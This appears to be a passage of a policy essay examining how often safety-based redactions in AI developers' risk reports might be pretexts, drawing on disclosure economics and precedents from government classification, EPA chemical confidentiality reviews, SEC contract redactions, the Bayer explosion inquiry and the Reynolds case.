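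A sender may also have an innocent reason for silence, which is that it has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to withhold.

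Suppose labels are free again, but a quarter of the apple sellers have never counted their apples. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 33 can now hide among them. Half of the silent sellers don't know their number, and the other half are concealing a low one. If only 4 percent of sellers hadn't counted, the cutoff would drop to about 17 apples, and four in five silent sellers would be concealing a low number. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information.

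A marked redaction rules out this second excuse because it shows that there was something to remove. An omission doesn't show this, so if a risk report never mentions a promised test, the developer may have skipped the test, disliked the result, or thought the result too dull to include. A published list of completed tests, even without results, would make the developer's silence easier to interpret.

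An information hazard resembles Verrecchia's disclosure cost, except that most of the harm falls on the public. In his model, managers disclose news that is good enough to outweigh the cost. But no news is good enough to justify publishing the missing step in a pathogen protocol, so a responsible developer redacts that step whether it makes the AI model look safe or dangerous. Readers therefore can't infer from an honest hazard redaction that the news is bad. A developer hiding something embarrassing can exploit this by claiming that its redaction also covers an information hazard.

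### The label is cheap talk

The label "removed for public safety" is what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that is free to make and hard to verify. According to Verrecchia's survey, cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. In repeated dealings, concern for reputation may be enough to keep the speaker honest. But a false redaction label may never come to light, so reputation gives a developer less reason to be honest about redactions.

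Verrecchia adds that firms often do better if they commit to a disclosure policy before they learn the information. A developer could do this by deciding, before it runs its tests, which kinds of detail it will redact. It would then be harder to choose a reason for redacting that suits an awkward result.

Grossman suggests another remedy for claims that buyers can't check. A car buyer can't easily verify how well a car was built, but can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace proof of quality. Buyers suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Similarly, a developer could let a trusted outsider read the redacted passages and publish a verdict on the stated grounds. If this were cheap and safe, honest developers would have a reason to do it, and readers could draw conclusions about those that refused. But the risk of a leak could be a good reason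 to refuse a review of the virus technique.

These models are better for understanding incentives than for predicting how often companies hide information. Verrecchia himself warns that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, more competition leads to more disclosure in some models and less in others.

### A hundred passages

A simple example shows how suspicious readers should be when a developer cites safety as the reason for a redaction. Suppose a draft risk report has 100 passages, of which ten are hazardous, ten are harmless but embarrassing, and eighty are neither. The developer redacts all ten hazardous passages and a share *s* of the embarrassing ones, citing public safety for both, and publishes the rest.

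Readers then see 10 + 10*s* hazard redactions, of which 10*s* are pretexts. The chance that any given one is a pretext is

10*s* / (10 + 10*s*) = *s* / (1 + *s*).

| Share of embarrassing passages hidden (*s*) | Hazard redactions | Pretexts | Chance that a given one is a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Even if a developer hides every embarrassing passage, half of its hazard redactions are genuine, so it would be a mistake here to assume that all of them are pretexts. If the developer hides only half of its embarrassing passages (*s* = 0.5), a reader who made that assumption would be wrong about two hazard redactions in three.

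The result depends heavily on the ratio of embarrassing passages to hazardous ones. If a developer cited safety to hide thirty embarrassing passages and ten hazardous ones, three in four of those redactions would be pretexts. With two embarrassing passages instead of thirty, one in six would be. A safety label therefore deserves more suspicion in a chapter on whether the company kept its promises than in a chapter on virology.

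Readers can't observe *s*. Fifteen redactions could all cover hazards, or ten could cover hazards and five could be pretexts. The chance that a document contains at least one pretext is higher than the chance that any single redaction is one. If each of four redactions independently has a one-third chance of being a pretext, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one is. The true figure would probably be lower, because a developer that mislabels one passage is likely to mislabel others, so pretexts would cluster in fewer documents.

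Readers who can't tell which companies mislabel redacted passages will be somewhat suspicious of all of them, including the honest ones. An honest company therefore has a reason to want its redactions checked.

### How much auditing deters a pretext

Suppose that hiding an embarrassing passage is worth *G* to the developer. An auditor checks a fraction *a* of hazard redactions and recognizes a pretext with probability *d* when checking one. A developer caught using a pretext incurs a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *adF*, so the developer expects to gain from hiding the passage when *G* is greater than *adF*.

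Suppose the gain from hiding, *G*, is 1, the auditor's chance of recognizing a pretext, *d*, is 0.5, and the penalty, *F*, is 5. If a share *a* of redactions is audited, the expected penalty is 2.5*a*, so auditing more than 40 percent of redactions deters the pretext. Doubling the penalty would halve that threshold to 20 percent. With the original penalty, an auditor half as good at recognizing pretexts would have to check more than 80 percent. If the auditor recognized only one pretext in five, the expected penalty would only equal the gain even if every redaction were checked.

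Under California's SB 53, no official has a right to read the redacted text, so the audit rate is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters. Even if the state audited every redaction, recognized half of the pretexts, and imposed the maximum fine of $1 million for each, the fine would deter a developer only if hiding the passage was worth less than $500,000. Hiding an admission that would delay a major launch could easily be worth more. But getting caught would also damage the company's reputation, and for a company known for caution, that damage could be far larger than the fine.

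The 40 percent figure also assumes that every embarrassing passage is equally worth hiding. If the gains from hiding them were instead spread evenly between 0 and 5, with the same penalty and auditor, auditing 40 percent of redactions would deter only a fifth of the pretexts, and 44 percent of the remaining hazard redactions would still be pretexts. Even if the auditor checked everything, a third of the remaining hazard redactions would be pretexts, because some secrets are worth hiding despite a good chance of getting caught.

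### What the model leaves out

Auditors also mistake honest redactions for pretexts. Suppose an auditor checks every redaction, recognizes half of the pretexts, and wrongly condemns one in ten honest hazard redactions. If *s* is 0.5, the auditor will make, on average, five correct accusations for every two false ones. If developers become more honest and *s* falls to 0.1, the auditor will make only one correct accusation for every two false ones, even though its error rates haven't changed.

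False accusations can also endanger the public. A developer that expects a fine for an honest redaction might publish the hazardous information instead, because other people would bear most of the harm. A larger fine makes this more likely, so it is a poor substitute for an auditor who understands the subject.

The model also leaves out over-cautious employees. Suppose it included some, and they redacted eight of the eighty ordinary passages as hazards. If *s* is 0.5, there would be 23 hazard redactions, of which 13 cover harmless text but only five are pretexts. An auditor who treated every harmless passage as a pretext would report a rate of 57 percent, when the true rate is 22 percent. Real figures on how many secrecy claims fail when checked could overstate pretext in the same way.

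Mixed redactions are harder to fit into the model. It counts the description of the weapons filter among the ten honest redactions because the description is hazardous. But if the managers who cut it cared only about competitors, *s* / (1 + *s*) is too low. If they also cared about public safety, the safety label was true, so a penalty for lying gives them no reason to reveal more, and they still benefit commercially from the secrecy. An auditor who found an email about competitors might then wrongly conclude that safety played no part in their decision.

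The model also treats all pretexts alike, although one that hides a failed safety test may matter more than nine that hide minor blunders. An auditor with limited time might do better to start with the redacted passages most likely to change the report's conclusions than to pick redactions at random. But a developer that expected this could leave the most damaging passage out of the draft. Auditing only the redactions gives developers more reason to do so, so the auditor also needs to compare the report with other records, such as the list of tests the developer had promised to run.

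## How many secrecy claims fail when they are checked

Nobody knows what share of AI developers' hazard redactions are pretexts, since very few people outside the companies have read what was removed. Some other fields have better data. US agencies mark documents as too dangerous to release, and a panel of senior officials can overrule them. Chemical companies claim confidentiality for what they tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has had to review many of those claims since 2016. Public companies redact parts of their contracts, and economists have studied when they do it and what happens to their shares afterwards.

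Many secrecy claims fail when someone checks them, but a claim can fail because the information is now too old to need protecting or because someone filled in a form badly. The claims that get checked are also rarely typical of the rest.

### Estimates from insiders

*Overclassification* means marking government information as secret when the rules don't justify it, or at a higher level than they justify. US officials choose among three levels of secrecy by forecasting harm. Information is Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave, as ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) explains. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, is the part of the National Archives that oversees classification.) A developer that redacts a passage as an information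 hazard makes the same kind of forecast.

The best-known estimates of overclassification are very high, and they come from people who handled secret documents. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought that only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission, said in 2004 that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. When a House subcommittee pressed Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, for a figure that same year, she suggested half.

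These are impressions, and none of the three had counted a sample of documents. Kean had been reading files about attacks that several agencies had failed to prevent, which gave those agencies an unusually strong temptation to hide embarrassing facts. The speakers may also have meant different things by overclassification. A document stamped Top Secret that should have been marked only Secret is overclassified, but the public still shouldn't see it.

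Better figures are hard to produce because the government doesn't know how much it classifies. The last published totals are from 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions, in which an official decides for the first time that something needs protection, and 49 million derivative decisions, in which someone carries an existing classification over into a new document. ISOO then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. In 2025 it told the president that overclassification was a longstanding systemic problem, but it couldn't give a percentage.

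### A rule against hiding mistakes

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification. Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error; to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency; to restrain competition; or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

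Most of the ban concerns an agency's purpose in classifying information. An agency may not classify a report because it is embarrassing, but it may classify an embarrassing report if publication would damage national security. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause, though embarrassment is not among its permitted grounds for secrecy.

The order is still in force. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) describes it as the source of the current rules, and officials were deciding appeals under it at the end of that month.

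On paper, the order treats excessive secrecy as seriously as leaking. It provides for sanctions against anyone who knowingly, willfully or negligently classifies information in violation of its terms, and it forbids classification when officials significantly doubt the need. In practice, leaking a secret can end a career or lead to prison, while an official who classifies a harmless memo will probably face no consequences.

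Suppose *p* is the chance that an official gets blamed for not marking a paragraph as classified, *L* is how much the blame would harm her, and *C* is how much marking a paragraph needlessly would harm her. She has reason to mark the paragraph whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. If *C* is zero, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of blame is enough. She can have this reason without hiding anything, so a system can produce a great deal of overclassification even if officials rarely use secrecy as a pretext.

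The Knight First Amendment Institute's proposals would raise *C*. Senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify would pay financial penalties, and employees who successfully challenged a classification in good faith could win an award. According to the article, most classification decisions are also subjective. For example, the State Department may approve a document for release, and the CIA may then insist that it stay secret. A record of failed secrecy claims will count honest disagreements like this as failures.

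### How often the appeals panel overrules agencies

One way for Americans to get a secret document released is to ask the agency that classified it for a review (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members read the full text and vote. Only the president can overturn the panel's decision.

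The panel has often disagreed with the agencies. From 1996 to the 2015 fiscal year, it reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, or about three in four, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success?* (2017). It declassified 694 completely. Results for shorter periods vary considerably. The table combines an early tally by ISOO, ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003) and a later presentation by ISCAP (2019).

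| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 1999 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 2002 | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

Partial releases are hard to interpret because the panel might have restored one sentence or nearly the whole document. A full release is clearer because it means the panel found nothing left to protect. Counting only full releases, the agencies' failure rates ranged from 11 to 54 percent.

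These numbers can't be applied to classified documents in general. The panel's 2,400 documents are about one for every 20,000 derivative decisions that agencies made in 2017 alone, and people chose them deliberately. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a core group of researchers and historians has filed most of the appeals, and these experienced filers presumably prefer documents they have some chance of getting.

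That preference can greatly inflate the failure rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 secret documents should be public, and researchers appeal over half of those but only a twentieth of the other 900. The panel then receives 50 wrongly secret documents and 45 rightly secret ones. Even if it judges every case correctly, it will overrule the agency in 53 percent of them, although only 10 percent of all the secret documents should be public.

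Another bias works in the opposite direction. An agency usually reviews a document before an appeal and can release whatever it no longer wants to keep secret, so the panel tends to get the harder cases. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Age also matters, because the panel decides whether information needs protection now. Many of its reversals therefore show only that an agency kept a secret too long. In August 2026, for example, the panel released seven documents containing CIA telegrams from 1962 and 1963, some about a planned coup in Indonesia, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*. An official who marked those telegrams secret at the time may have been right to do so.

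Some secrecy claims are upheld even after sixty years. In 2026 the panel also withheld in full a 1963 telegram classified Secret, under an exemption for human intelligence. In another case that year, it released parts of a document about sites surveyed for Project Greek Island, a Cold War bunker for Congress, and kept the rest secret.

Finally, most appeals have not been decided. The panel decided 24 in the 2019 fiscal year and had 1,286 waiting, which would take more than fifty years to clear at that pace. Over 1,200 are still waiting, and more than half reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Under new procedures, staff will look for appeals that could set a precedent and settle many others at once. That should help requesters, but it will make the decided cases even less like a random sample.

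### Audits and inspections

An auditor who picks documents from an agency's files avoids the bias that appellants introduce. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices at least twice, first by 2013 and again by 2016. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that some documents in a small sample were wrongly marked as classified, but found no indication that the problem was widespread.

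That is far from Kean's three-quarters. The difference may partly reflect which documents each of them read, but an auditor also asks the narrower question of whether the employee followed the classification rules. Most employees classify by following a guide, which lists the kinds of information their agency protects and at what level. If the guide is too cautious, an employee can follow it perfectly and still classify a document that didn't need to be secret, and an auditor who checks the document against the guide will pass it.

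The guides themselves are often defective. ISOO's report to the president describes a line-by-line review of nine guides from the Departments of Commerce and State and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Only one met all the requirements. Two lacked a signature or didn't properly name the responsible official, two failed to give a classification level for each element of information, and one didn't properly specify when secrecy should end. Another three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user.

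Calling this an error rate of 89 percent would be misleading, because a missing signature has no bearing on whether the information in a guide is dangerous. The sample was also only nine guides, which ISOO didn't draw at random from the whole government. The lack of proper reasons in some guides is more worrying than the missing signatures, because an employee who doesn't know why something is secret can't tell when the reason no longer applies. There were about 840 derivative decisions for every original one in 2017, so a vague entry in a guide can affect many documents.

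Statistics on marking errors have the same problem. An auditor might find that most documents in a sample have some defect, such as a missing date or an unidentified classifier, even though nearly all of them contain real secrets. A correctly marked document can also contain nothing that needs protection. Anyone using an audit to estimate pretext has to find out what the auditor counted as an error, and even an unjustified classification is a pretext only if the official knew it was unjustified.

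### When chemical companies had to explain themselves

Unlike most government officials, companies have a profit motive for secrecy. The best figures on their secrecy claims come from claims made under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. A company that reports to the EPA under this law can claim that some of the information is confidential business information. Congress amended the law in June 2016, and companies now generally have to explain why the information qualifies when they make a claim.

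EPA has 90 days to review each claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and it must also review at least a quarter of most other claims. It chooses that quarter by taking every fourth submission it receives. Because neither companies nor their critics can decide which claims EPA checks, the result is much closer to a random sample than anything in the record on classified documents.

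By April 1, 2025, the EPA had finished 10,693 determinations on confidentiality claims, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved all the claims under review in 6,483 cases (61 percent), denied all of them in 3,042 (28 percent), and split its decision in 1,168 (11 percent). It therefore denied at least some of the claims in about two in five of the decided cases. Companies withdrew their claims in another 573 cases.

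The failure rate was much lower at first. The National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* gives an early count of 523 full approvals among 572 determinations. The table shows how the running total changed after that.

| Running total as of | Determinations | Approved | Denied | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 667 | 91% | 2% | 6% |
| January 2021 | 1,581 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
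| October 2024 | 10,229 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| April 2025 | 10,693 | 61% | 28% | 11% |

The first row comes from Denison's *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, and the second and third come from EPA's counts of January 2021 and October 2024. The rows are running totals, which hide how much the results vary between periods. Subtracting each row from the next shows that EPA denied about 64 percent of the cases it decided between December 2019 and January 2021. Of the 464 cases it added between October 2024 and April 2025, it approved only 32 percent in full.

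The industry's honesty probably didn't change this much. EPA may have become stricter, or it may have worked through a batch of poorly prepared submissions. It also changed its counting method in August 2021, so that a submission about twenty chemicals usually counts as twenty cases, and one careless company can add many denials to the total. EPA warns that it may have to correct earlier figures. One example is the number of cases still under review, which the page lists as 17,364 although its other totals imply only about 7,500.

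### What a denial means, and what an approval means

EPA can reject a claim without finding that the company had nothing to protect. It first checks that the company has certified the claim, clearly identified the confidential information, supplied a version with that information removed, and, if it is hiding a chemical's identity, provided a generic name that describes the structure. Denison found that the early denials included a standard explanation that some of the claimed information had turned up in a public data source. That is a good reason to reject a claim, but the employee who made it may not have checked whether the information was public.

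Under one EPA rule, a company could lose a valid confidentiality claim if a firm further down the supply chain failed to claim and substantiate the confidentiality of the same chemical's name. The rule required this of firms that reported the chemical using only an accession number, a code that stands in for the confidential name. The D.C. Circuit (2024) held that this loss of protection conflicted with the statute and struck down that part of the rule.

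Many other claims ended because companies did not defend them. The 2016 amendments required companies to reassert and substantiate existing claims for the names of chemicals on EPA's national inventory. In May 2020 the agency listed 2,812 chemicals that it expected to lose confidentiality, according to its *CBI Information for the 2020 Chemical Data Reporting Submission Period*. It has since published names in batches of 377, 579 and 1,109, according to its *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*.

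The size of that list suggests that many companies will keep a secrecy claim when it takes no effort and drop it once they have to explain it. But some probably made mistakes. In January 2021 EPA announced that it would reopen the reporting period so that companies could correct their claims, but it later decided not to.

EPA's approval of a secrecy claim doesn't prove the claim is valid either. Denison, then a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued that EPA was accepting claims the law doesn't allow. He pointed out that health and safety information is generally not eligible for protection, yet EPA had approved the redaction of entire safety data sheets. One of these, eight pages long, appeared in the public file as a single blank page. EPA had also let companies conceal the identity of the chemical in at least 23 notices warning of a substantial risk.

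EPA gave the same one-sentence reason for 608 of its approvals, essentially that the submission met the requirements and the company had adequately supported its claims, so its explanations revealed little. Schwarz and Denison (2018) had earlier requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and complained that EPA was neither making companies substantiate their claims nor reviewing them. Their organization campaigns for disclosure and may read the exceptions narrowly. Still, it is easy to verify that a safety data sheet is blank, and if Denison is right about the law, the early approval rate of 91 percent reflects EPA's leniency more than the soundness of the claims.

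The review system also does little to discourage weak claims. When EPA denies a claim, the main consequence is that the information becomes public, as it would have if the company had never made the claim. A company that doesn't lie in its certification therefore risks little beyond the cost of the paperwork. In the audit model above, the penalty *F* would be close to zero, so even checking every claim would do little to deter weak ones.

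The figures also don't measure how often companies use one reason to disguise another. A manufacturer that wants to keep a formula from its competitors can say so, because the law accepts commercial value as a reason for secrecy. EPA usually rejects such a claim because the information didn't qualify, and the company may still have been candid about its motive.

### Bad news in company contracts

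Financial redactions are a closer parallel to the problem of hidden motives. Public companies in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where investors can read them. For many years, a company had to request confidential treatment to redact a passage. It could redact the passage if disclosure would cause competitive harm and the passage was not material to investors, but it could not do so to hide bad news.

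Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, tested whether companies were using redaction requests to hide bad news. They couldn't read the redacted passages, so they used short selling as a sign that managers had bad news. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Short sellers do a lot of research, and earlier studies had found that they and managers know many of the same things, as the economists explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022). The measure is *residual* short interest, the part of short selling that a statistical model of the company doesn't account for.

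Companies with more of this unexplained short selling were more likely to request confidential treatment. That fits the theory that some managers redact contracts to hide bad news. If they do, the competitive harm they claim is a pretext or, at best, only part of their reason for redacting.

The evidence is indirect, however. A company in trouble may have honest reasons to redact more, because it has more to fear from competitors. A rival that learned the terms of its main supply contract could use them to drive it out of business. A correlation across companies also doesn't show what share of redactions hide bad news. It would look much the same whether the share was one in twenty or one in three, provided troubled companies made most of those redactions.

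Economists have found other motives for redaction that the SEC's rule didn't mention. In *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, Yoo (2019) used the expiry dates of union contracts, which companies can't easily move to suit their disclosures. Companies redacted more when negotiations were imminent, especially when the union had trouble predicting how well the business would do. In *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs*, Su reports that companies redact more when they face tougher scrutiny from the tax authorities. Bao, Su and colleagues found in *Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance* that managers also redact more when they face a takeover threat.

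Yoo's result is particularly useful because of when the redactions increased. A company's trade secrets don't become more valuable just because its union contract is about to expire, so a rise in redactions then is hard to explain by competition. An outsider could look for similar patterns elsewhere without reading any of the redacted text.

There is also some evidence about materiality. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, point out that the SEC's two conditions were close to contradictory, because if publishing a passage would seriously hurt the company, investors would usually want to know what was in it. They found that when a company filed a redacted contract rather than an unredacted one, its share price took significantly longer to reflect information and insiders traded more. Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders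 who sold shares after such a filing made higher profits over the next six months, particularly if the company had undisclosed bad news or trade secrets.

These studies suggest that passages companies called immaterial often mattered to investors. But companies choose which contracts to redact, and those contracts may be more complicated or concern newer technology. Prices might adjust slowly to them even if nothing were redacted.

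In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to get approval before redacting. A company now marks the redaction and states that the passage meets the standard, and SEC staff can ask for the full text afterwards. This resembles SB 53, except that no California official has a comparable right to see the text. It is hard to tell from the number of redactions alone whether advance approval had kept companies honest, because honest and dishonest redactions could both be expected to increase once redacting became easier. A better test is whether investors were missing more important information after the change than before it.

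### Applying the figures to AI developers

These failure rates can't be applied to AI safety documents. Even within EPA's program, under the same statute, the share of cases in which a company lost at least part of its claim rose from 9 percent in the first 667 determinations to 68 percent in the latest batch. An estimate for AI developers would depend at least as much on who checked the claims.

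Government officials who withhold information predict danger but don't usually profit from secrecy. Chemical companies and other businesses do profit from it, but they openly claim commercial harm. An AI developer that redacts information as hazardous predicts danger and may also profit from the redaction. Its employees have the same reason as government officials to remove too much, and nobody whose pay depends on the company's success has much reason to correct them. The two motives together probably produce more unjustified redactions than either alone, but no study has measured this.

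ISCAP's rate of full release would probably overstate how many hazard redactions in a new AI risk report are unjustified, because the panel mostly reviews documents that are decades old, while the report describes current models whose weaknesses someone could exploit today. A developer that wanted to hide a bad result could also omit it instead of redacting it.

Time limits are a bigger problem. Under Executive Order 13526, officials are supposed to set a date or event for declassification, and historically valuable records normally become public after 25 years unless they are exempt. Most confidentiality claims by chemical companies now expire after ten years unless the company reasserts and substantiates them. Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that the first claims lapsed in June. *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (Marrapese, 2026) reports that the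 list had 294 entries. The proportion that companies renew will be a useful new measure of how many claims were still worth making.

AI developers have no schedule like the chemical industry's for reviewing secrecy claims. SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted text for only five years, so a developer could lawfully delete it before a review on that schedule would have come due. After that, nobody could check whether the redaction was justified.

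A shorter schedule might suit much of this material. A jailbreak for a model that no longer exists is useless unless it also works on newer ones, and a training trick that every competitor has discovered is not a secret. If developers had to renew their redactions every two years, many of the redactions would probably lapse, as many old secrecy claims did when chemical companies had to defend them. But it would be reckless to let a missed filing release something like the missing step in a pathogen protocol.

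EPA's practice of checking every fourth submission would be easy to copy, but a single AI report has too few redactions for the results to mean much. If half of a developer's redactions were unjustified, a reviewer who checked four at random would still find all four justified about one time in sixteen. Finding sixty in a row justified would be far more reassuring, since that would happen less than one time in twenty if even 5 percent were unjustified. To collect sixty, a reviewer would probably have to combine several reports, and perhaps several companies, but combining companies would average careful developers with careless ones.

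## Cases where a safety reason proved to be a cover

Proving that a safety reason was a pretext requires evidence of motive, such as emails or testimony, which outsiders seldom see. The best-documented case is Bayer CropScience's use of a port security law after a fatal explosion. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also left emails about how it labeled its own records. The most famous and most disputed case is a claim of military secrecy that the Supreme Court upheld in 1953.

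### Bayer and the port security law

On the night of August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), the record of an April 2009 hearing, the blast sent the 5,000-pound tank flying through the production unit. By chance, it did not fly toward another tank about 80 feet away, which held almost seven tons of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed about 4,000 people when it leaked in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

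Bayer was the only company in the United States that still stored large amounts of MIC. After Bhopal, DuPont had switched to a process that used up the chemical as soon as it formed. So the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents and publishes its findings, wanted to know how much MIC Bayer kept and whether it could manage without the stockpile.

Bayer responded by invoking the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002. The law covers waterside facilities, including chemical plants, and protects *sensitive security information* (SSI), which is unclassified information whose release could help someone attack such a facility. A company decides for itself which of its documents fit one of the 16 SSI categories, and agencies normally assume the label is correct. In February 2009, just after the Board told Bayer it was planning a public meeting, the company claimed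 about 2,000 pages it had already handed over should be treated as SSI. The Board could still read them, but its chairman, John Bresland, testified that he and his investigators could have lost their jobs for revealing SSI at the meeting.

Some secrecy was justified, since a tank of MIC beside a university is an obvious target. The Coast Guard, which oversees security at these facilities, reviewed the Board's slides for the meeting and asked it to remove only the time of day when workers transferred MIC within the plant. An attacker could use that detail, and the public could understand the accident without it.

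The committee's staff reviewed more than 200,000 pages of records and found a Bayer presentation dated January 13, 2009. It gave only one specific reason for keeping the MIC documents confidential: the Board might use them to recommend that Bayer reduce or eliminate its stockpile. Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, confirmed that he had seen the presentation but described that reason as one employee's speculation.

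Buckner (2009) explains in his written testimony, *Statement of William B. Buckner*, that Bayer began to study the maritime law because of questions the Board asked Bayer's employees on January 15. If both dates are right, someone at Bayer had written down a business reason for secrecy two days before the company started looking into the security reason.

On February 23 an outside lawyer for Bayer emailed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, about the language of its citations. He said the agency should be "liberal" in its review for sensitive security information (SSI) and should strike references to any equipment, piping or document involving methyl isocyanate (MIC) or chlorine. That rule would remove references to maintenance failures as well as to security weaknesses. Rear Admiral James Watson of the Coast Guard, who first saw the email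 at the hearing, could find no connection to transportation security on a quick reading.

Buckner's statement also includes an admission of motive, which outsiders almost never get. Buckner listed "legitimate security concerns" among the reasons for seeking the label, but conceded that Bayer also wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less MIC or stop making it. Buckner said the company's pursuit of the label was "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring".

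Buckner said "in part", so the Bayer case as a whole is closer to a mixed redaction than to a pure pretext. He also pointed out that Bayer had given the investigators the information, and that neither the company nor the agencies had dealt with SSI in such an investigation before. Bayer expected that security rules would keep it from fully defending its precautions in a public debate. But that concern can't justify labeling material that had no bearing on security. If employees labeled such pages only to keep MIC out of the news, the label on those pages was a pretext, whatever the company's reason for labeling the others.

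Nobody at the hearing established how many pages that was. Buckner testified that outside lawyers had judged only 12 percent of the documents Bayer sent them to be SSI, but he didn't make clear whether the disputed material was all of those documents or just the 12 percent. The Coast Guard had not reviewed the disputed material.

The law also encouraged honest over-caution. Watson knew of a penalty for failing to label SSI but not of one for applying the label wrongly. Representative Michael Burgess wondered whether a company in Bayer's position might label too much to stay out of trouble. That explanation would have been hard to rule out without the January presentation and Buckner's admission.

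The labels hindered the investigators' work even though they had the documents. Bresland testified that his staff had spent so much time on the dispute that they had put another investigation, into a fatal explosion at a sugar refinery, on hold. He also worried that the final report, typically 100 to 150 pages, would have to go to the Coast Guard for another review.

### The bomber report in *Reynolds*

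In October 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members.

The government first argued that Air Force regulations protected such documents, but a judge rejected this. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter then added a new reason, that the plane had been on a secret mission. Reginald Harmon, its chief legal officer, swore that the Air Force could not hand over the material "without seriously hampering national security". A reason given only after another has failed deserves some suspicion, though a lawyer may also prefer to try a routine argument before drawing attention to a secret.

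In *United States v. Reynolds*, the trial judge ordered the government to let him read the documents so that he could check its claim that they contained military secrets. The government refused, so he treated the Air Force's negligence as established, and the widows who had sued won. The Supreme Court reversed that result in 1953 without having read the documents, and the widows settled for 75 percent of what the trial court had awarded them. Courts still use the framework from that decision when the government makes such a claim.

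In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned that the Air Force had declassified its accident records, and she ordered the ones about her father's crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without detail and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The group concludes that the affidavits were false. One surviving widow and the engineers' children asked the courts to set aside the settlement, arguing that the government had deceived the judges.

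The families lost in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), an appeals court opinion that set a very demanding standard. They had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court, and that the fraud had in fact deceived it. The evidence had to be "clear, unequivocal and convincing". Because the alleged fraud consisted of sworn statements, the families also had to prove perjury by showing that the statements could not reasonably be read as true.

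The case depended on what Finletter had meant by "its". He had sworn that the plane carried confidential equipment and that "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families argued that "its" referred to the equipment, about which the report revealed very little. The government argued that it referred to the plane, and a report on why a B-29 crashed naturally includes information about how a B-29 works. Aldisert preferred the government's reading because it is more natural to speak of an airplane's mission than of a piece of equipment's. The widows had also taken "its" to mean the airplane's in their own brief to the Supreme Court.

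That was enough to decide the case, so Aldisert did not have to determine whether the report contained any real secrets about the mission or the equipment. A footnote lists some details that might have been sensitive, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the project's need for a bomber that could fly at 20,000 feet and above. Aldisert added that a court would owe the government some deference on this point, because it is nearly impossible to know which small facts would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

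The critics and the court reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. The critics compared the report with the affidavits, which had given the impression that releasing it would expose important secrets, and found that it mostly described negligence. The court asked whether the sworn sentences were true on some reasonable reading, a test that a badly misleading statement can pass.

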